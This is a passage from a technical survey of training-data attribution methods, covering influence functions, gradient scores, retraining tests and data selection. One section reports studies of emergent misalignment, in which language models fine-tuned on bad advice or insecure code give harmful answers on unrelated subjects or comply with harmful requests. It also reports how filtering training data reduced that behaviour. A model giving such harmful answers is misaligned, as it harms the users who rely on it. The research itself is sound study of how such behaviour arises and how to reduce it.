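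The best horizon may also have grown at lower learning rates because each update moves the model less, so it takes more updates to cover the same amount of future training. This could happen even if the estimates were perfect. The experiment did not test $K = 0$, so it does not show how well a bare one-step score would have done. The longest horizon tried was 25, so an even longer one might have been better at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$.

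For language models, the best horizon was only two steps. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on a small part of Tulu 3, a collection of instructions, and chose data using 16 examples from TyDi QA, a set of questions in many languages. The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on the TyDi QA test set. Lower perplexity is better. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added parameters.

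| Selection method | All parameters, half the data kept | All parameters, 80% kept | LoRA, half kept | LoRA, 80% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, scored in advance | 2.152 | 2.175 | 1.955 | 1.910 |
| SGD-influence, scored during training | 2.029 | 2.055 | 1.810 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, scored in advance | 1.957 | 1.939 | 1.868 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, scored during training | 1.886 | 1.933 | 1.764 | 1.859 |

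Scoring in advance means computing the scores from a completed run, then training a new model on the best examples. AdamW-influence did best when it scored data during training with a short horizon, though with 80% of the data kept, its advantage over the version scored in advance was within the margin of error. Deng and colleagues attribute the advantage to errors that build up over a full run. But scoring during training also benefits from adapting to the current model, while scores made in advance describe a model that trained on different data. Deng and colleagues add that scoring in advance may remain competitive, or even do better, when training is short or the learning rate is low.

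TracIn is the closest of these methods to a plain sum of one-step scores, and it had the highest perplexity in every column. That result alone doesn't show that one-step scores select data badly, because TracIn differs from the best method in optimizer, horizon and when it scores the examples. The comparison also doesn't include a randomly selected set of the same size, so it ranks the methods but doesn't show how much any of them helped.

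Matching the score to the optimizer does not always improve selection. *OptiSelect* (Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi, 2026) tested bare one-step scores for choosing pretraining data. With AdamW, scores adjusted for AdamW worked best. With Muon, an optimizer that reshapes the update to each weight matrix so that its directions have roughly equal strength, scores adjusted for Muon did worse than both AdamW scores and plain gradient dot products. The Muon scores relied on a simplified model of how the optimizer responds to an example, which may have caused the failure. Each configuration used only one random seed.

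Reinforcement learning provides more direct evidence that a one-step score can miss a training example's long-term effect. In each round of online reinforcement learning, a model acts in an environment and then trains on the data it has just collected. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) removed single samples from one round and followed the effects through later rounds. In a simulated moon landing, some samples that stabilized the craft looked harmful at first but improved its later performance. One-round scores also overrated samples from late in an episode.

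On two simulated walking tasks, Liu and colleagues removed groups of samples, retrained the models over two consecutive rounds, and compared the results with the scores' predictions. On one task, the linear datamodeling score was 0.055 for gradient dot products and 0.191 for scores that followed the effects through later updates; on the other, it was 0.138 and 0.218. Following the effects raised the correlation, but all four values are low. Removing a sample also changes what data the model collects afterwards, but including this made almost no difference to the correlation on either task.

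To filter out harmful samples, Liu and colleagues look ahead by up to five rounds, but stop sooner if the model's average reward falls. In six simulated environments, their filter reached the same performance as ordinary training with 45% to 75% of the data, compared with 53% to 86% for a filter based on gradient dot products within one round. Looking further ahead takes more computation, because the method first trains through the whole window of rounds, then goes back and trains again without the samples it rejected.

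## Agreement with retraining after examples are removed

Leave-one-out retraining has the longest possible horizon, since an example's absence affects every update. Influence functions predict its results well for regularized logistic regression, but by 2020 researchers had found that they often failed on neural networks. In a 2020 study cited by Bae and colleagues, Basu and colleagues called the estimates "fragile" and found that their accuracy varied with the network's width and depth, the strength of weight decay, the method of inverting the Hessian and the choice of test example.

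### Five sources of disagreement

Bae and colleagues divided the disagreement into five parts. They built a series of models leading from the retrained network to the one an influence function predicts, changing one thing each time:

1. *Warm-start gap.* Train without the example from the finished parameters instead of the original random ones.
2. *Proximity gap.* Add the penalty for moving away from the finished parameters that damping implies.
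3. *Non-convergence gap.* Replace the training loss with a penalty for changing the model's own predictions.
4. *Linearization error.* Treat the network's outputs as linear in its parameters and the loss as quadratic in the outputs.
5. *Solver error.* Replace the exact matrix inverse with an iterative approximation such as LiSSA.

The model after the third change is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) described earlier. Bae and colleagues call the differences introduced by these three changes "gaps" because each change alters the quantity being estimated, whereas linearization and the solver only introduce errors in estimating it.

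For each network, the researchers deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and measured how far each change moved the network's outputs on the training data. All five parts were small for logistic regression. For the neural networks, which ranged from small digit classifiers to a two-layer transformer trained on text, the three gaps accounted for most of the disagreement. The other two parts, the linearization and solver errors, were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

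The table shows the Spearman correlation between influence scores and three measured changes in test loss on MNIST. The networks are an MLP and progressively larger image classifiers.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
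| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 deletions, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.23, so the differences between networks mean little. But the correlations with retraining from scratch average almost exactly zero, while those with the PBRF are all clearly positive.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining. They propose the PBRF as a new standard for testing the scores, because it is easier to compute than retraining and can still identify influential or mislabelled examples. However, the PBRF is by design the quantity that an influence function approximates. A close match shows that the linear approximation and the solver work well, but not what would happen if someone deleted an example and trained again.

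Damping shifts the disagreement from some parts to another. As Bae and colleagues increased damping, the solver and linearization errors shrank and the proximity gap grew. The gradient dot product, the limit of very strong damping, has no solver error and very little linearization error, but it estimates the effect of removing examples on a model whose parameters can hardly change. Longer training reduced the disagreement by shrinking the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay reduced it by shrinking all five parts.

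### Noise in the retrained models

Retraining can itself be the source of a low correlation. According to *Better Hessians Matter*, Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute much of the apparent error in leave-one-out comparisons to random initialization and training. The paper also cites Epifano and colleagues, who trace part of the fragility reported by Basu and colleagues to the design of the evaluation.

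Suppose the random noise in one measured effect is ten times as large as the true spread of effects between examples. By the earlier formula for seed noise, even perfect predictions would then show a Pearson correlation of only about 0.10 with one pair of runs per example and 0.58 with fifty pairs. Unless we know the noise, we therefore can't tell from a correlation near zero, with one retraining per example, whether a score is useless or perfect. Bae and colleagues retrained from the original initialization, which removes one source of noise, but they trained only one new network for each deleted example.

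In reply, Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose measuring the average effect over many seeds, which also changes the significance of the warm-start gap. Removing an example can change the average loss by moving the minima that training might reach or by changing how often training reaches each one. An influence function estimates only how the minimum near the trained model moves. If the removal hardly changes how often training reaches each minimum, averaging scores over several trained models can still predict the average effect, even though no single retrained network resembles the original.

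### Does a better Hessian predict retraining better?

*Better Hessians Matter* tested agreement with retraining, using enough runs to average out much of the noise. For each setting, the researchers drew 100 random halves of the training data and trained a network on each half with 50 seeds, which made about 5,000 networks per setting. This was feasible because the networks were small MLPs and the data set had only 1,617 training images of digits, each 8 by 8 pixels.

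They compared five versions of the influence function, from the exact Hessian to increasingly rough approximations. The linear datamodeling score generally fell at each step:

- the exact Hessian, which was slightly better than or equal to the Gauss-Newton matrix
- the Gauss-Newton matrix
- the Gauss-Newton matrix without interactions between layers
- EK-FAC
- K-FAC.

The effect of an approximation depended on how long the network had trained when the researchers computed the scores. In a network with eight layers, replacing the exact Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix after 10 epochs caused less than 4% of the total approximation error, but 72% of the total drop in the linear datamodeling score. After 1,000 epochs, it caused 0.04% of the error and 5% of the drop. The Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out part of the curvature that shrinks as the model fits its training data, so omitting it matters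 most early in training. The methods also had more similar linear datamodeling scores near convergence.

This seems to conflict with Wei and colleagues' finding that the full Hessian made LiSSA less accurate at predicting further training. How the matrix was inverted may explain the difference. *Better Hessians Matter* inverted it directly, discarding curvatures smaller than $10^{-4}$ in absolute value and keeping the rest, including negative ones. LiSSA's iteration diverges along directions of negative curvature unless damping cancels it, so LiSSA may be unable to use the extra information in the full Hessian.

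The comparison does not include the gradient dot product. Because the dot product ignores curvature, the trend suggests that it would have scored below K-FAC on these networks. This is an extrapolation and may not hold for larger networks, because errors in approximating the inverse Hessian can outweigh the benefit of including curvature.

Methods that follow an example through training, such as SOURCE and MAGIC, may predict retraining better than any function of the final model. Ilyas and Engstrom introduced MAGIC in 2025 as "near-optimal" data attribution. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that both methods may agree more closely with leave-one-out retraining but are difficult to scale to many queries. That limitation matters less to someone with one fixed held-out set than to someone who wants to explain thousands of different outputs.

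### Mislabelled data as a substitute test

Because influence functions matched retraining poorly, many researchers judged attribution methods by whether they could find mislabelled examples. Simple scores often do well on this test. Yang and colleagues used photographs that people had labelled, some of them incorrectly. They fine-tuned a ResNet-34 image classifier, removed the 5% of training examples that each method ranked as most harmful, and retrained it five times.

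The table gives the average test accuracy over five data sets. Three of these contain the CIFAR-10 images, with 9%, 17% and 40% of the labels wrong.

| Method of choosing the 5% to remove | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 80.90% |
| TracIn | 80.07% |
| SOURCE | 81.06% |
| EK-FAC | 81.26% |
| DataInf | 81.78% |
| LiSSA | 82.05% |
| Gradient dot product | 82.27% |
| Length of the example's own gradient | 82.45% |
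| Gradient dot product averaged over five perturbed models | 82.93% |

The gradient dot product did better than every method that approximates the inverse Hessian with held-out data, and it ran more than 100 times as fast as LiSSA, EK-FAC or DataInf. On four of the five data sets, removing the examples selected by TracIn, which averages dot products over checkpoints, left the classifier less accurate than removing none. Yang and colleagues suggest that an example's scores at different checkpoints can cancel out.

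The results show that a simple score can help clean data, but they are much weaker evidence that the score predicts the effect of removing individual examples. Ranking examples by the length of their own gradients beat the plain dot product on average, although this ranking uses no held-out data and doesn't distinguish helpful examples from harmful ones. It works because mislabelled examples tend to have long gradients, so a method can do well on this test by finding examples that the model fits badly.

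The test also removes only one group of examples for each method, so two methods that select the same 5% get the same result even if they rank the remaining 95% in opposite orders. When 40% of the labels are wrong, removing 5% of the data can eliminate at most an eighth of the errors, so the test doesn't show whether a method could find the rest.

Yang and colleagues also tested logistic regression, where the inverse Hessian exists and the usual objections to influence functions don't apply. They flipped the labels of the 5% of training examples that seemed to make the model most vulnerable to altered test inputs. Average accuracy under attack rose from 70.77% to 78.38% with the dot product and 78.26% with EK-FAC. The small difference between the two methods suggests that choosing a single group of bad examples often doesn't require an accurate Hessian.

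In a toy problem with 200 points and 20 flipped labels, the dot product separated the flipped labels from the correct ones in a three-layer network, but influence scores did not. Yang and colleagues attribute this failure to errors in the approximate inverse Hessian. On a simpler problem with logistic regression, the two scores were almost perfectly correlated.

### Tracing grammar and facts to training sentences

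Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to check attribution methods on language models trained from scratch. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences their filter had identified as having a particular grammatical property. If only the model trained on the full corpus answered a test question correctly, they treated the removed sentences as responsible. They then checked whether the attribution methods ranked those sentences highly.

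This design shows that a group of sentences mattered, but it doesn't measure the effect of each one. A method can pass by finding the right kind of sentence, even if its scores poorly predict how much removing each sentence would change the loss.

The models used the GPT-2 design and trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text. Those with up to 1.3 billion tokens had about 125 million parameters, and the larger ones had 356 million. Each test question was a pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and the model passed if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The researchers studied four properties:

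- *Quantifiers after "there".* "There are few cars" is grammatical, but "There are all cars" is not.
- *Question words.* "Which girls ran?" is grammatical, but "Which ran girls?" is not.
- *Negative polarity items.* Words such as "anymore" need a suitable context, such as a negation, so "I'm not playing anymore" is grammatical but "I'm playing anymore" is not.
- *Reflexive pronouns.* "The boy hurt himself" is grammatical, but "The boy hurt herself" is not.

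Removing the relevant sentences usually made the models worse. At 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 49.9% on reflexives, from 86.0% to 54.0% on negative polarity items and from 58.7% to 44.5% on question words. Accuracy on quantifiers fell less, from 98.1% to 91.3%, perhaps because the filter missed some sentences.

Sindlinger and colleagues compared gradient similarity, which uses no curvature, with TrackStar and K-FAC. All three scores are cosines computed at the final checkpoint, so gradient similarity here is the normalized form of the one-step score. They subtracted each training sentence's influence on the ungrammatical sentence from its influence on the grammatical one. For the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the table shows the average percentage of the ten highest-scoring training sentences that contained the property.

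| Property | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Question words | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Negative polarity items | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC was the best of the three methods on every property. Gradient similarity found more than twice as many relevant sentences as TrackStar for question words, although Sindlinger and colleagues describe it as consistently the weakest. It was only slightly worse for quantifiers, so the benefit of a Hessian approximation depends on the approximation and the property.

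The researchers also tested BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives more weight to rare words. BM25 found reflexives with 100% precision, matched the best attribution method on question words and did worse on the other two properties. Searching for the word was enough for reflexives because the researchers had identified those training sentences by the pronouns themselves, and each test pair isolated the pronoun. Still, a gradient method that needs a trained model and a pass over millions of sentences reached only 30% on reflexives.

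The precision figures may understate how much the gradient methods found. Most of K-FAC's other top sentences were related to the property. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, might help a model learn that "the boy hurt himself" is correct. But the researchers did not retrain without these related sentences, so it is unclear how much the model learned from them. More than 96% of the reflexive sentences K-FAC found contained the same pronoun as the test sentence, which suggests that it relied heavily on shared words.

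#### Facts

Facts were harder to trace. Sindlinger and colleagues used a benchmark of 7,731 relations, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They considered only facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten training sentences, and counted a fact as learned if the model chose the right answer with three different wordings. They created the filtered corpora by removing sentences with both names, and sentences with just one of them unless that name was very common.

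This lowered the share of learned facts only from 20.5% to 17.3% for a model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. For the model trained on the general corpus, the share fell from 18.8% to 15.1%. TrackStar was the best method for finding sentences with both names, K-FAC was close behind, and gradient similarity was the worst. The best precision was only 35% on the general corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. BM25 did worse than the best attribution method when it compared right and wrong answers, because the answers differed in only one name and any sentence with that name matched about equally well.

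On Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." also scored high. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to normalization, which can introduce a bias of its own by increasing the weight of a single name in a very short text.

Some of the facts may not have been traceable to the removed sentences. On Wikipedia, 261 facts were learned only by the full model and 158 only by the filtered model. The researchers suggest that removing a name can help with other questions because the model is less likely to give that name as a wrong answer. Random variation could also contribute, since they trained each model with a single seed and shuffled its data separately. If chance changes were equally common in both directions, they could account for as many as 158 of the 261 facts. The same calculation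 for reflexives gives 103 of 354, so the grammar results are more reliable.

How the researchers compressed or simplified the gradients also affected the scores. In a check on 16 queries for each property, K-FAC and EK-FAC scores had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.97 when the gradients were compressed in the same way. A different shortcut simplifies the query gradients so that one pass over the training data can score a whole batch of queries. Its scores correlated with the others at only 0.20 to 0.75. Two implementations described as the same influence function can therefore disagree more than two that use different approximations of the Hessian.

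### Tracing unwanted behaviour after fine-tuning

The Hessian may help less in fine-tuning. Sindlinger and colleagues cite *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment with Data Attribution* (Jaburi, Paulo and colleagues, 2025) as finding that the identity matrix and EK-FAC often match in this setting. Emergent misalignment occurs when a language model trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, also starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

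Some of the same researchers tested this by retraining in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. A second model rated about 45% of the fine-tuned model's answers to 44 test questions as misaligned. The researchers then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model 12 times for each method, with different starting values and data orders.

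Removing a random fifth of the training examples barely changed the rate. Removing the fifth with the highest EK-FAC scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Across three kinds of bad advice, EK-FAC produced only a slightly larger difference than the cosine similarity of gradients. When the researchers extended the experiments to ten other models, they used cosine similarity because it was much faster and largely agreed with EK-FAC.

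The short training run may help explain the agreement. With 5,900 examples in batches of 16, each example appeared once in a run of about 370 updates, so later training had little time to change its effect. The run also trained only a small set of added parameters.

The scores were also informative about less extreme examples. Paulo and colleagues sorted the data by influence, divided it into ten equal groups and trained a model on each. Training on the most influential group produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random tenth of the data, and training on the least influential group produced a rate about 20 points lower. The rate showed a clear downward trend from the most to the least influential group, though it did not fall at every step. Part of the difference came from how well the models learned to give the bad advice itself, since models trained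 on the least influential fifth also gave less of it.

To get these scores, the researchers had to replace the held-out loss with a measure of misalignment. They sampled ten answers to each question, rated them and weighted each answer's gradient by how far its rating was from the average for that question. This cancels features that all the answers share, such as being in English or giving advice. *Concept Influence* (2026) also ranked training examples for emergent misalignment and checked the rankings by retraining. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, it found that ordinary loss-based scores favoured examples related to generic concepts in the query, while scores based on the unwanted trait found relevant examples more directly.

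An example can look harmful without contributing much to the behaviour. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, had a 0.9998 chance of ranking a random bad example above a random good one (the area under the curve), compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet filtering by EK-FAC changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by WildGuard. This is a further reason to distrust tests that only count how many bad examples a method finds.

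Rosser and Lee got a much worse result for EK-FAC in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, used each method to remove half of the mixture, and retrained.

| Method of choosing the 6,000 to remove | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
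| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Similar changes in internal activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. The activation method removed fewer risky examples than EK-FAC but reduced misalignment much more, so the number of bad examples removed was again a poor predictor of the effect. With about 800 answers per model, the difference between EK-FAC and random removal is within sampling error. The study's data, mixture and definition of the behaviour all differed from those of Paulo and colleagues, so it is hard to say why EK-FAC did so much worse here.

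Rosser and Lee then tried to remove ordinary habits, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings were valid, from a version of OLMo 3 7B fine-tuned on about 25,000 documents. For most habits, removing the 10% or 25% of documents ranked highest by EK-FAC, probes or a language model judge had no more effect than removing the same number at random. The exception was refusal of harmful requests, which the judge and the probe were best at reducing.

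The removals may have failed for reasons other than poor scores. Removing 10% of the data did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less, even though only about 0.2% of the documents combined "valid" with words such as "feeling" or "concern". Removing all the bold formatting from the training documents didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text either. Even training only on coding problems increased every habit somewhat, except refusal.

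Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had already learned most of these habits before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning only made it act more consistently as an assistant. If so, almost any assistant-like data would bring out the habits, and removing one part of it would have little effect. An accurate attribution method should then predict a small effect from removing any example. A ranking alone can't show that all the effects are small, because it always puts some examples at the top.

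Filtering training data can work better when the behaviour emerges during that training. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, OLMo 2 7B was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and began complying with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Removing the examples flagged by a probe and retraining significantly reduced this behaviour.

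## Choosing training data by one-step scores

Experiments that choose new training data test the effect of adding high-scoring examples, rather than removing examples as in the retraining experiments. This is a more natural test of a one-step score, which simulates adding one example. Usually, researchers score a large pool of candidates, train one model on the highest-scoring part, and train another on a random selection of the same size.

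Selecting examples by score can improve a model even when the scores are poor predictors of each example's effect. Suppose that the scores and the true effects are normally distributed and have a correlation of only 0.3. The true effects of the top fifth by score will then average 0.42 standard deviations above the mean of the pool, compared with 1.4 for perfect scores. Selection can also work simply because the scores favour clean, well-written text, which would help almost any model. A failed experiment is equally hard to interpret, because the chosen examples may duplicate one another, or the held-out data may not represent the final tests well.

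### MATES

*MATES*, whose derivation from the influence function was examined earlier, measures one-step scores for a small sample and predicts the rest. Yu and colleagues trained language models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text. The first 10,000 updates used random data. They then repeated four steps:

1. Set aside 80,000 examples (20,000 in later rounds), train the current model on each one for a single step, and measure the drop in loss on 1,024 passages from LAMBADA, a word-prediction test.
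2. Fine-tune BERT to predict these scores from the text alone.
3. Score the whole pool with BERT and draw a fifth of it at random, giving higher-scoring examples a better chance.
4. Train on the selected data for 10,000 updates.

Measuring one score for the larger model took about 2.5 seconds on one graphics processor, so the 160,000 measured scores took about 14 hours on eight processors, compared with four days for training. Each round had roughly 26 million candidates, and scoring all of them this way would have taken the same eight processors about three months.

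BERT's predictions had a Spearman correlation of about 0.7 with the measured scores after 40,000 updates. When Yu and colleagues trained BERT only once, on scores from a fixed checkpoint, the correlation with the current model's scores stayed below 0.5. Individual scores could change greatly between rounds. A page about American football ranked second among 80,000 examples after 20,000 updates and about 23,000th after 30,000 updates.

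The table gives average accuracy on nine tests of reading, common sense and knowledge.

| Selection method | 410M parameters | 1B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.5% | 46.4% |
| LESS | 44.6% | not tested |
| DsDm | 44.9% | 46.7% |
| QuRating | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| SemDeDup | 45.2% | 47.1% |
| MATES | 45.8% | 47.5% |

DsDm estimates influence once, using a separate model. QuRating predicts a text's educational value from ratings by GPT-3.5, and SemDeDup removes texts with nearly the same meaning. SemDeDup achieved more than half of MATES's improvement at both sizes without estimating the effect of any example on held-out loss.

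Yu and colleagues give each average a standard error of 1.3 or 1.4 points, about as large as the gains themselves. But these figures are means of the nine tests' standard errors, and such a mean overstates the uncertainty of an average score. If the errors on different tests are independent, the standard error is about 0.45 points for each average and about 0.64 points for the difference between two averages. The gains of 1.3 and 1.1 points are then about 2 and 1.7 standard errors. This calculation accounts for the limited number of test questions but not for variation between training runs.

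LESS, the Adam-adjusted score described earlier, needs a gradient for every candidate, so the 410M experiment took about 39 times as much computation with LESS as with random selection. With MATES it took 1.3 times as much.

### A comparison with simpler methods

In a short test of 200 updates, Yu and colleagues selected data by the measured one-step scores instead of BERT's predictions. Average accuracy was 45.6%, against 45.4% with the predictions and 44.8% with DsDm. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of methods in a similar test. They partly trained a 1-billion-parameter model on FineWeb, another collection of web text. They then used each method to choose 10% of a million candidates and trained the model on that selection for 200 more updates. The methods that needed held-out data used LAMBADA, and all of them added random noise to the selection, with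 the amount tuned separately for each method.

| Selection method | Accuracy from the 10,000-step checkpoint | Accuracy from the 30,000-step checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.73% | 49.83% |
| MATES (predicted one-step scores) | 47.76% | 50.13% |
| Similarity of internal activations | 47.54% | 50.23% |
| BM25 word search | 47.49% | 50.26% |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 47.56% | 50.26% |
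| Measured one-step scores | not tested | 50.36% |
| Educational-quality classifier | 47.73% | 50.63% |

In the later test, repeating a method with different seeds changed its average by no more than about 0.1 points. The difference between measured one-step scores and gradient similarity is therefore too small to matter, and so is their advantage over a word search. The classifier beat both scoring methods by more than the variation between seeds. It predicts how educational a text is, without using the model being trained or the held-out passages. At the earlier checkpoint, MATES and the classifier were nearly tied.

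The one-step scores may still have predicted held-out loss, because the accuracies come from seven other tests, and the passages that best teach a model to predict words in LAMBADA may not best prepare it for science questions. The short run may also put MATES at a disadvantage, since new scores are normally measured as the model changes. But for improving a model generally, the classifier was at least as good, and Jiao and colleagues estimate that it used slightly less computation than MATES and about a tenth as much as gradient similarity.

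### Selecting data for fine-tuning

Choosing data by one-step scores should be easier in fine-tuning, where the held-out data can come from the task the model is meant to learn. Jiao and colleagues chose 10,000 of 200,000 instructions for fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, making a separate selection for each of three tests.

| Selection method | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Reasoning (BBH) |
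|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of three runs | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
| Weighted similarity of activations | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 |

LESS was no better than random selection on any of them. The three random selections differed by up to 1.5 points, so small differences in the table are not meaningful. Jiao and colleagues also used gradients from a single checkpoint, whereas the original LESS combines gradients from several.

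Jain and colleagues got better results with *Train on Validation*, which trains briefly on the held-out data and scores each candidate by how much its loss changes. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on instructions from three collections: Slim Orca, Alpaca GPT-4 and Alpaca GPT-3.5. Across five experiments, they varied which collection was the target and which were in the pool. They repeated each experiment ten times with newly drawn data, and every run made the same number of updates, however many examples it used.

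With 8,192 selected examples, their method gave a lower test loss than random selection in all five experiments. The improvement was small when the pool and the target were both Slim Orca, as expected when every candidate already comes from the same source as the target. In some experiments, the method reduced the loss at least as much as doubling the number of randomly chosen examples did. It also beat LESS in four of the five experiments. LESS did slightly better when the target was Slim Orca and the pool contained only the two Alpaca collections.

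This experiment tests the score more directly than the pretraining comparisons do, because it measures loss on new examples from the same source as the held-out data. It still provides little evidence about individual scores. Jain and colleagues chose half of the selected examples at random to add variety. One version of the score also uses the absolute value of each change in loss, so a candidate can rank highly whether training on the held-out data made its text easier or harder to predict. That version can find relevant data without separating helpful examples from harmful ones.

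Jain and colleagues also trained a smaller model to find people's names in text. Their method again beat random selection, but LESS did not.

### Selection within each batch

Other methods score data at every update, so the scores always describe the current model. GREATS, published in 2024 by some of the researchers behind *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, works this way. At each update, training draws more candidates than it needs and keeps those that seem most useful together. Fan and colleagues generalize the method to different optimizers in *OptiSelect*. If $S$ is the set of examples already chosen for the batch, the score of the next candidate $z$ is

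$$\eta\, g_{\text{val}}^\top u_z - \eta^2\, u_z^\top \sum_{z' \in S} u_{z'}.$$

Here $u_z$ is the example's gradient after the optimizer rescales it. With plain gradient descent, $u_z = g_z$, a case Fan and colleagues identify with GREATS. The first term is then the gradient dot product, and the second penalizes candidates that resemble those already chosen.

An exact penalty would include the Hessian of the held-out loss. Fan and colleagues replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which can make the penalty far too small. In the two-parameter example with a learning rate of 0.01, the penalty for adding a second copy of A should be 0.01, enough to cancel that copy's gradient dot product. With the identity matrix, the penalty is 0.0001, so the second copy looks almost as valuable as the first.

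The optimizer affects which examples score highly. AdamW's rescaling favours examples with large gradients in coordinates where gradients are usually small. Lion uses only the sign of each coordinate, which depends mostly on momentum from earlier updates. A single example rarely changes a sign, so the candidates get nearly identical scores and their ranking contains little information. In its ideal form, Muon ignores any part of an example's gradient that would stretch the momentum matrix without turning it, but the experiments used an approximation that does not ignore it.

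Fan and colleagues trained models with 124 million and 720 million parameters, keeping half of the candidate examples at each update. They computed the held-out gradient on questions from five question-answering tasks. The table gives the loss on correct answers to other questions from the same tasks. AdEMAMix is a variant of Adam with an additional, slower momentum. Sophia divides gradients by an estimate of curvature, and D-Muon is a version of Muon.

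| Optimizer | 124M, no selection | 124M, selection | 720M, no selection | 720M, selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.361 | 3.241 | 2.995 | 2.891 |
| AdEMAMix | 3.410 | 3.274 | 3.004 | 2.908 |
| Sophia | 3.486 | 3.458 | 3.049 | 3.026 |
| Lion | 3.417 | 3.399 | 3.018 | 3.022 |
| D-Muon | 3.455 | 3.471 | 2.993 | 2.944 |

Selection helped most with AdamW and AdEMAMix, which use the same scoring rule. Fan and colleagues attribute the differences between optimizers to how widely the scores vary. If scores are normally distributed, the best half averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so selection gains little when the standard deviation is small. This explanation fits the results for Lion. But a wide spread alone doesn't make a ranking accurate, since multiplying every score by ten would widen the spread without changing the ranking.

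They also tested scoring rules that didn't match the optimizer used for training. When AdamW trained the model, selecting data with the rules for Sophia or Lion was barely better than not selecting at all. Sophia's rule is the closest of the five to an influence function, because it divides each coordinate by estimated curvature. Plain gradient dot products beat most of the other rules. Sophia's poor result suggests that a rough curvature correction can be worse than none, but the evidence is weak because each configuration was run with only one seed.

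These comparisons give both models the same number of updates, but the model trained with selection processed twice as much text to choose its batches. When Fan and colleagues compared models that had processed equal amounts of text, selection gave worse loss and accuracy than ordinary training with all five optimizers. Selection could therefore save updates on these models, but not text or computation. Drawing more candidates would not solve this, because Fan and colleagues calculate that the gain per candidate is highest when the method keeps exactly half. The best quarter of the candidates averages 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.8 for the best half, but filling a batch from the best quarter requires processing twice as many candidates.

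### Interactions within a group

MATES, LESS and *Train on Validation* score every candidate separately, although the chosen examples will train the model together. If a page scores highly, similar pages probably will too, so a selection made strictly by score can fill up with near-duplicates. Yu and colleagues compared strict selection with partly random selection over the last 10,000 updates of their 410M model. Taking the highest-scoring fifth gave an average accuracy of 45.2%, and adding some randomness gave 45.8%. That difference could be chance, but Jiao and colleagues also found that the amount of randomness could determine whether a method beat random selection.

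In *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of choosing training examples. One chose examples by their individual scores, and the other added them one at a time based on their joint effect with those already selected. The two selections diverged after about a hundred examples, which is less than one batch in modern pretraining.

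This result need not conflict with the earlier *MATES* experiment, in which scores from single examples agreed with their estimated shares in batches of 16. That experiment estimated each example's average contribution over several batches, and most pairs of web pages are largely unrelated. Selection brings similar examples together, which makes interactions more common.

Their method, Group-MATES, learns about interactions from pairs. The researchers trained the current model on one example and then on another, and measured the total drop in held-out loss. They did this for 80,000 pairs and fitted a small model that predicts the joint effect as

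$$s(x_1) - \alpha \left( \frac{\text{sim}(x_1, x_2)}{\beta} - 1 \right) s(x_2).$$

Here $s$ is the predicted score of a single example, and $\text{sim}$ is the cosine similarity between the fitted model's internal representations of the two texts. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ start at 1 and change during fitting. At their starting values, a second example with a similarity of 1 adds nothing, one with a similarity of 0 counts in full, and one with a similarity of −1 counts double. In one pair of texts that reinforced each other, the first solved an equation using a greatest common divisor and the second defined greatest common divisors.

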